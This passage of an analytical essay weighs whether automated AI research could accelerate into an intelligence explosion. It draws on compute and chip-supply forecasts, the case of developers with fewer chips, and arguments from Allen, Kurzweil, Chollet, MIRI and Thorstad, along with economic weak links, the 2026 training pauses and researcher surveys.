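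People can become the bottleneck in the same way. Anthropic warns that human review will hold up development if Claude writes code faster than people can check it. The company already uses an automated reviewer. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

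OpenAI reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026. This is a closer measure of research progress than lines of code. However, the company's compute had also grown a great deal since 2025, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase came from the agents.

One Anthropic project shows how a large gain in an experiment can shrink when the method is applied to a commercial model. Anthropic gave a group of AI agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined running time and $18,000 of compute. But the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

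How much all this speeds up the search for better algorithms is mostly guesswork. Hyperdimensional starts from a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a laboratory's algorithms become about four times as efficient each year. With ten times as many researchers, the essay suggests, the yearly gain might rise tenfold if many easy improvements remain, or it might only double or rise by a fifth. The essay also argues that deciding which research gets the scarce chips would still depend on office politics, which is much harder to automate than programming.

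AI progress on public tests has sped up. Anthropic points out that the length of task an AI can complete now doubles about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. Coding agents can't have started this acceleration, because METR's data show the faster pace as far back as 2023, and Claude still wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code in early 2025. The agents may be helping to sustain it, though.

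In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six of the newest models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This agrees with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that the feedback loop is getting stronger but is still below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

### A forecast for 2030

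If compute helps set the pace, the supply of chips matters, and so does everything the chips depend on. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030, considering each limit separately.

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several American sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
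| Chips available for one run | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 400 times the size of Grok 4's, would probably be possible. It expected power to run short first and chips second, with the latency wall further away.

The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16,000 H100 chips. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needed about 1,700 watts, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times as large as Llama's. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200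 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

Epoch AI thought American AI data centers might have about 30 gigawatts of power by 2030. If the largest company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for one training run, the run would have 8 gigawatts. That is only a small margin over the 6 gigawatts it would need, which is why power came first on the list.

Training compute has so far grown at about the rate the forecast assumed, roughly fourfold a year. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Fourfold annual growth from there leads to 5 × 10^26 by July 2025, which is what Grok 4 used. At the same rate, companies would reach 2 × 10^29 in late 2029. The match so far is only limited support for the forecast, because the hard part concerns the years still to come.

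Power has grown faster than Epoch AI's central case, in which the capacity of American AI data centers rose by 47% a year. The largest AI data center has grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024, but this is only weak evidence about total growth because a single site can outgrow the industry for a while. Chip efficiency has also improved slightly faster than Epoch AI assumed. Power may still become the main limit later, because arranging a new supply takes three to five years.

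### Packaging, memory and money

According to the forecast, the tightest bottlenecks in making AI chips were advanced packaging and the production of high-bandwidth memory. Advanced packaging joins processors and memory closely so that data can move between them very quickly. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Both exist to move data, so the need for bandwidth inside a chip also limits how many chips companies can make.

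Production has still grown quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google. Epoch AI estimates that their computing power equals that of two million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. If shipments grew 2.5-fold a year from that level, TPUs alone would add up to about 160 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2029. Epoch AI's central estimate for a single training run was 100 million H100 equivalents. One company could use only a fraction of the world's chips for such a run, so the total supply would have to be several times as large. That seems possible if production keeps growing that fast.

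New chips have improved even more for running agents than for arithmetic. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index of the world's capacity to run agents, which takes account of memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By this index, capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Forecasts that count only FLOP may therefore underestimate how quickly companies can add automated researchers.

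Epoch AI's forecast left open whether anyone would pay for what it projected. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were expected to make nearly $700 billion in capital expenditures in 2026, and that even this would not buy enough compute to meet demand.

AI companies have to commit to compute spending far in advance. By autumn 2026, Anthropic had promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute, and it held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Only about $70 billion of the spending was due within a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. The company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeded its plans, it had to buy $5 billion of short-term compute at a much higher price.

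The extra cost is a direct sign of scarcity, and the lead time matters for an intelligence explosion. If software suddenly began to improve much faster, a company could outbid others for existing chips, but somebody would already have ordered most of the chips it could use in the following year. Models that assume a fixed stock of hardware are therefore a fair approximation for an explosion that lasts a few months. Over several years, companies would have time to order and receive more chips.

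Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studied Anthropic's plans and concluded that money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Another Epoch AI analysis from 2026 found that most AI compute is probably not used for frontier AI work, so the leading laboratories can still grow by taking a larger share. But a company that started with a tenth of the world's AI chips and increased its stock fourfold a year, while the world's stock grew 2.5-fold, would need all of them within five years. Capital spending on AI is already approaching a trillion dollars a year, and Epoch AI thinks that speeding up the whole buildout would require dramatic economic changes.

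### What a slowdown in compute would cost

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker examined this possibility in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their model assumes that more compute allows both larger training runs and more of the research that improves algorithms. Since compute and the length of task that AI can complete both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, the researchers deduce that the two growth rates must be proportional. If compute began to take twice as long to double, task length would too, so a task-length doubling time of four months would become eight.

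Such delays add up. Under a projection of OpenAI's future compute, AI that can complete month-long tasks 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than if the trend simply continued.

The result depends on the assumption that algorithms improve only as fast as compute allows. That assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, so the study isn't evidence against one. It does show how much a forecast based on past trends assumes about the supply of chips.

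### Developers with fewer chips

Chinese developers offer the closest thing to a real test. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so companies such as DeepSeek have had to work with less or worse hardware than their American rivals. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Denain and Wu note that the H800 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links. The early restrictions therefore reduced bandwidth more than arithmetic speed, and DeepSeek still trained a competitive model.

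The gap in total compute is much larger. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. OpenAI's research budget in 2024 was more than 20 times that of Z.ai or MiniMax.

The gap in capability is smaller than this might suggest. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best model in cybersecurity that anyone can download, matched the level the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The effective compute of the largest training runs grows about 10.7-fold a year, based on the figures in the section on brain comparisons, so a company with a tenth of the leaders' training compute and equally good algorithms would be about a year behind. A lag of six to seven months corresponds to a less than fourfold gap in effective compute.

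Z.ai seems to have done better in this field than you would expect from its hardware, though the ranking might differ in other fields. One reason could be that scarcity made its researchers more inventive, which would lend some support to the idea of a software intelligence explosion.

A simpler reason is that followers can learn from leaders. They can read published methods, hear rumors and avoid approaches that have already failed. They can also train their models on the answers of better ones. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot, another Chinese developer, collected. They also mention that one of Z.ai's models often identifies itself as Claude, but this is very weak evidence of such training, since the web is full of text that Claude wrote.

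If copying were enough, the followers could skip most experiments and spend their compute on final training runs. MiniMax's higher share of compute for final runs fits this explanation, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Epoch AI also doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep advancing during that time.

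The size of the hardware gap is also uncertain. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Chinese developers are also turning to domestic hardware. Z.ai says in a job advertisement cited by Epoch AI that it trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Chinese chips.

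The restricted developers learned much of what they know from companies with far more chips, which makes the comparison less useful. Their short lag is good evidence that a method needs less compute once somebody else has found it, but weak evidence of how quickly anyone would have found the method with Z.ai's compute.

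## Complexity, institutions and the opinions of researchers

Developers with few chips cannot show how much hardware matters, because they have learned so much from richer rivals, but several writers argue on other grounds that hardware is not decisive. Some think AI capability will not accelerate for long, however many chips there are. Others accept that it might, but expect the economy to change at its usual slow pace. These claims need different evidence, because a laboratory could build extraordinary AI that hospitals and construction firms barely use, and steady progress in AI could still transform an economy that adopts it widely.

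### The complexity brake

In 2011, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves wrote an article disputing Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. Developers could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, by copying a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch, but Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. To understand the brain by then, neuroscience would have to speed up massively, but they expected a "complexity brake", because each level of understanding reveals a more complicated one beneath it. Copying a brain would not avoid the problem, since a scan shows the parts but not how they behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their comparison with bird flight, which nobody could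 simulate from a diagram of a bird's anatomy.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that the article cited only an essay of his from 2001 and ignored the arguments in his book. He mainly argued that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks, because it has to fit into the genome. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which are for the brain. Most of the brain's detail would then come from repeating a few patterns many times. He also denied that software improves slowly, citing a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of 43,000.

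The genome argument puts a limit on the program's length, but even a short program can take decades to discover. The planning problem is a good example of fast progress in software, but it is only one problem.

Neither side's view of neuroscience mattered much, because developers built AI from scratch and have got a long way without a detailed theory of the brain. Allen and Greaves had judged AI research to be far from this goal and unlikely to speed up. AI Impacts comments that their article alone gives too little support to judge such claims. Allen and Greaves's specific forecast now looks too pessimistic, although 2045 is still some way off.

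The more general idea of a brake still stands. For example, the writer Ramez Naam supposes that designing a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard, and calculates that a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design only a machine 70% as intelligent as itself. That figure is lower than his assumption implies, because the team built a machine more intelligent than itself. If the same rule applies at every step, a team with an intelligence of 1 builds a machine of 2, which builds one of 2.8, which builds one of 3.4, and the series levels off at 4.

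The milder version still produces no runaway. But in that version, each machine is a single mind that gets no more time than the original team. A machine that can be copied thousands of times puts far more effort into the problem, and whether that is enough for a runaway depends on r, the returns to software research. The brake is a reason to measure r, but it does not establish that r is below 1.

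### Chollet on minds and their surroundings

François Chollet, who created the machine learning library Keras, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that a brain is only one part of a system that also includes a body, other people, tools and culture. Improving the brain alone would do as little as speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory. He noted that people with exceptionally high IQs do not have proportionally exceptional power over the world, and that a gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have had few chances to use the gift. On this view, civilization builds AI, and it has been improving its own tools for a very long time without an intelligence explosion.

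MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) goes through the essay almost line by line. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) Some of the dispute is about a theorem. Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems, and concluded that general intelligence does not exist. MIRI replies that the real world is much more orderly than the average of all possible worlds, and illustrates this with an old rule for predicting coin flips. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives

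probability of heads next = (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of heads as the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. After 150 heads and 75 tails, this is 151 ÷ 227, or about two-thirds. The rule can learn the bias of any coin, so it is more general than one that always answers 73%. A person is more general still, because a person sees at once that a coin is alternating between heads and tails, which the rule does not detect. None of them can beat chance on a fair coin, but one can still be better than another in a world full of patterns. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore does not rule out machines more general than people.

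MIRI also argues that the abilities of gifted people don't show the limits of AI. All human brains have roughly the same size and design, so we can infer little from their differences about what a very different machine could do. People learn Go from teachers and centuries of recorded games, but in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed that accumulated knowledge in three days by playing against itself.

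Go is a favorable case, though, because its rules never change and a computer can play millions of games in simulation. An AI that does research on AI has to learn from trial training runs, which need chips. To the extent that Chollet is right that intelligence depends on its surroundings, those surroundings include the computing power available for experiments, so his argument against an intelligence explosion makes hardware more important.

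Chollet's other main claim is that science advances at a roughly constant rate even though it builds on its own results. Physics, he wrote, made about as much progress from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. As knowledge grows, researchers spend longer in training and work in narrower fields. In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he calls recursive self-improvement real but says that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

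MIRI broadly agrees that recent science has progressed linearly, but blames human institutions and the need to educate every new person from the beginning. Software, by contrast, can be copied with its knowledge intact. MIRI also cites the exponential growth of world output as evidence against the claim that self-improving systems progress only linearly. Neither example settles much, because nobody has a unit for measuring progress in physics, the world economy grew partly because the population did, and even exponential growth is not an explosion.

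The reply contains a rare attempt to compare brains with hardware. MIRI guesses that progress might be 50 times as fast if AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast but used ordinary computers, and at most five times as fast if they had ordinary brains but processors 1,000 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, faster thinking therefore matters at least 2.4 times as much as faster hardware. Ho and Whitfill's weights, by contrast, make experimental compute about twice as important as labor. MIRI's numbers are guesses from 2017, when experiments were far smaller, but the contrast shows how little researchers agree on this.

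### Thorstad's burden of proof

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He attacks only the strong hypothesis that intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His example is a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

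Thorstad regards such growth as so unusual that only very strong evidence could make it believable. Past acceleration is not enough, because fast growth often levels off. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted world population to a curve that reached infinity in 2026. The curve described the past well but failed as a forecast because birth rates fell, for reasons that the equation left out. The population in 2026 is about eight billion, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion.

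Thorstad adds that ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first. He argues that more capable researchers do not change this, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

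The growth models already include falling research productivity, and research output can still grow if the workforce grows fast enough. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for the singularity account for this decline. He is right that even a slow decline compounds over many rounds, but growth in the research workforce compounds too.

He also gives physical limits, such as heat and the cost of factories, as a reason. He notes that most forecasters expected Moore's law to end this decade or thought it already had. So far, slower progress in transistors has not stopped the growth of AI hardware, because companies have bought many more chips.

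Perhaps Thorstad's most original argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. The best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of 33 million, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. If this pattern holds, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

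The result depends on the scale. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means winning odds of about ten to one, and 800 points about a hundred to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure that grows exponentially. The length of task that AI can complete is now an obvious candidate, since it grew exponentially along with compute from 2019 to 2025. But it is only one measure, and doubling at a steady rate is still far short of the growth he argues against.

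Thorstad then examines opposing arguments, including Chalmers's proposal that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence was that relatively small differences in people's capacity for design seem to lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing designed a computer, for example, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the beginning of the field, when discoveries were easiest. He also objects that the example concerns the capacity for design, not intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much less able to design such machines. This criticism is persuasive, and newer arguments for an intelligence explosion rely on estimates of r instead.

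Another defense is to give up the strong hypothesis. The paper *rebooting the singularity* separates weak from strong versions and argues that the weak version faces much less compelling objections, yet is nearly as worrying for AI safety. This seems right, because a few years of progress at several times the recent rate would not require intelligence to grow without limit. Most of Thorstad's reasons for doubt get stronger the more orders of magnitude the growth is supposed to span, so they are weakest against the short bursts that Forethought and others have modeled.

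### Weak links

Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks comes from economics. The economist Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back a whole process its "weak links". Suppose a project consists of ten necessary tasks that take a day each. If AI makes nine of them instant, the project still takes a day, so output rises only tenfold. The table shows what happens when the nine tasks become faster but not instant.

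| Speed of nine of the ten tasks | Days for all ten | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 | 1 |
| 2 times as fast | 5.5 | 1.8 times |
| 10 times as fast | 1.9 | 5.3 times |
| 100 times as fast | 1.09 | 9.2 times |
| Instant | 1 | 10 times |

Speeding up nine of the ten tasks from ten times to 100 times their original speed does not even double output. By then it is better to work on the tenth task. If the other nine are instant, making the tenth twice as fast doubles output to 20 times its original level.

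The weak links that slow AI research may differ from those that slow the wider economy. In a laboratory, the step that still holds up the work might be a training run or a person checking the results, while in house building it might be pouring concrete or waiting for a permit. AI research could get past its weak links years before construction does, or years after.

The usual reply is that people look for ways around a bottleneck as soon as it starts to cost them money. MIRI notes, for example, that the world economy did not run out of wheat in 1200 and stop growing. An AI company that is short of human reviewers has a strong incentive to automate reviewing, and one short of experiments will look for methods that need fewer. But this takes time, and some bottlenecks, such as a court's right to hear an objection before construction starts, are hard to remove because people want them.

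A tenfold limit on acceleration rules out a singularity in the strict sense, but it leaves plenty of room for a threefold acceleration, which needs AI to take over only about two-thirds of the working time. Weak links are therefore strong evidence against unlimited acceleration, but rather weak evidence against a few years of extraordinarily fast progress.

### Adoption and institutions

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people and institutions determine how fast AI changes the world. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of products from those methods, and adoption as separate processes. To show how slow adoption can be, they give the example of electric motors. Factories took decades to gain much from them because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan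 and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

This is a convincing account of why the economy may lag behind AI, and recent evidence fits it. The length of task that AI can complete has been doubling faster, while the Stanford indicators for July 2026 showed no break in the trend of output or productivity. But the same figures could also mean that AI is not yet very useful outside programming.

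The argument is much weaker as a reason to think capability will not accelerate. An AI company can give a new model to its own researchers on the day training finishes, without rebuilding a factory or asking a regulator for permission. Coding agents, for example, spread rapidly among OpenAI's researchers. A software intelligence explosion would require a handful of companies to change how they work, and they are unusually eager to do so.

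Cunningham and colleagues make a similar separation in their models. They call research "automatable" when AI can do it as well as people at the same cost, but note that companies may still employ people because adoption is slow or the law requires it. They also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to find better algorithms from the broad ones that most valuable work requires. If the narrow capabilities improved very quickly while the broad ones barely improved, a laboratory would see an acceleration that nobody else noticed. They add that politics and regulation could substantially slow deployment even if every technical condition for acceleration holds.

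Frontier AI needs ever more chips, which customers must eventually pay for. If most industries adopt AI slowly, revenue will disappoint investors and computing capacity will grow more slowly. Slow institutions could therefore hold back AI capability, but only over the years it takes to finance and build new capacity. They would do little to stop a burst of progress on chips that companies already own.

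### The training pauses of 2026

Institutions can also act on the laboratories directly. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training for safety reasons, although they had the chips, money and staff to continue. This is the clearest recent case of something other than hardware limiting the pace of development, and it shows that managers can stop at least part of the work when they judge the risk to be too high.

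The pauses may not have slowed AI progress much. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, it moved most of the freed chips to other models, so the restriction changed what its researchers worked on more than it reduced their work. Even a complete stop has a limited effect if it is short. A company that halts everything for one month in twelve loses at most a twelfth of its year. To cancel out a doubling in the pace of research, it would have to stop half the time.

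The pauses are evidence of what companies were willing to do in a year when their closest competitors had similar worries, not of whether AI progress could accelerate if nobody intervened. A company that feared losing its lead might decide differently, and so might a government. Hardware can affect the decision, because a developer with a large lead in chips risks less by waiting.

Safety pauses differ from other brakes on progress, such as electricity shortages, because the case for them gets stronger as models become more capable. If companies keep pausing for safety reasons, faster progress will bring more frequent interruptions, which works against the feedback loop. AI could reduce this effect by doing much of the safety work, if people have good reason to trust the results.

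### What researchers and forecasters expect

Surveys can collect judgments that nobody has written into a model. Katja Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors of papers from two leading machine learning conferences of 2015, and 352 replied. Only some of them were asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast within five years. They were asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct.

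| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely | 12% |
| Likely | 17% |
| About even | 21% |
| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

Half of the respondents thought a singularity unlikely, but nearly a third thought it likely, so the idea was already more than a fringe opinion. Four out of five authors did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. The answers also predate large language models. As Thorstad notes, forecasts of human-level AI in the same survey changed with the wording of the question, which suggests many respondents did not have a settled view.

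AI Impacts has also asked researchers how much less progress there would have been over a past period if one input had grown only half as much. It asked this separately about cheaper hardware, researcher effort, data, funding and better algorithms. This is close to asking whether hardware determines the rate of progress. But the inputs overlap, since funding buys hardware and pays the researchers who find the algorithms. Someone could reasonably think that halving the growth of any one of these five inputs would have reduced progress by 40%, and those reductions add up to 200%. The answers can show which inputs researchers consider important, but not what share of the progress each one caused.

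In a 2025 pilot study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 8%.

These numbers are lower than Forethought's 57% chance of three years' progress in one year, but they are compatible with it, because Forethought assumes that AI has already taken over all the research. If a threefold acceleration is possible only after that takeover, the experts' 20% implies about a 35% chance that the takeover happens in time (0.20 ÷ 0.57), and the superforecasters' 8% implies about 14%. Much of the disagreement could then be about when AI will be able to do the research rather than what follows. A pilot is too small to show this reliably. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a year or two, in areas where the past was a better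 guide.

Interviews add detail, but interviewees mostly describe the limits of their own work. The NanoGPT contestant who blamed a shortage of ideas was training a tiny model, while Alex Paino, who warned that many methods fail at large scale, had worked on GPT-4.5. Both are probably right about their own projects, but neither could see what would happen if a whole laboratory had half the chips or a thousand times the researchers.

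The heads of AI companies are better placed to know, but they also have the most to gain from being believed. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the singularity had arrived. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Altman also described the change as "one crazy exponential" without a single tipping point. If the change is exponential, as he says, it is not a singularity in either of the senses that concern growth.
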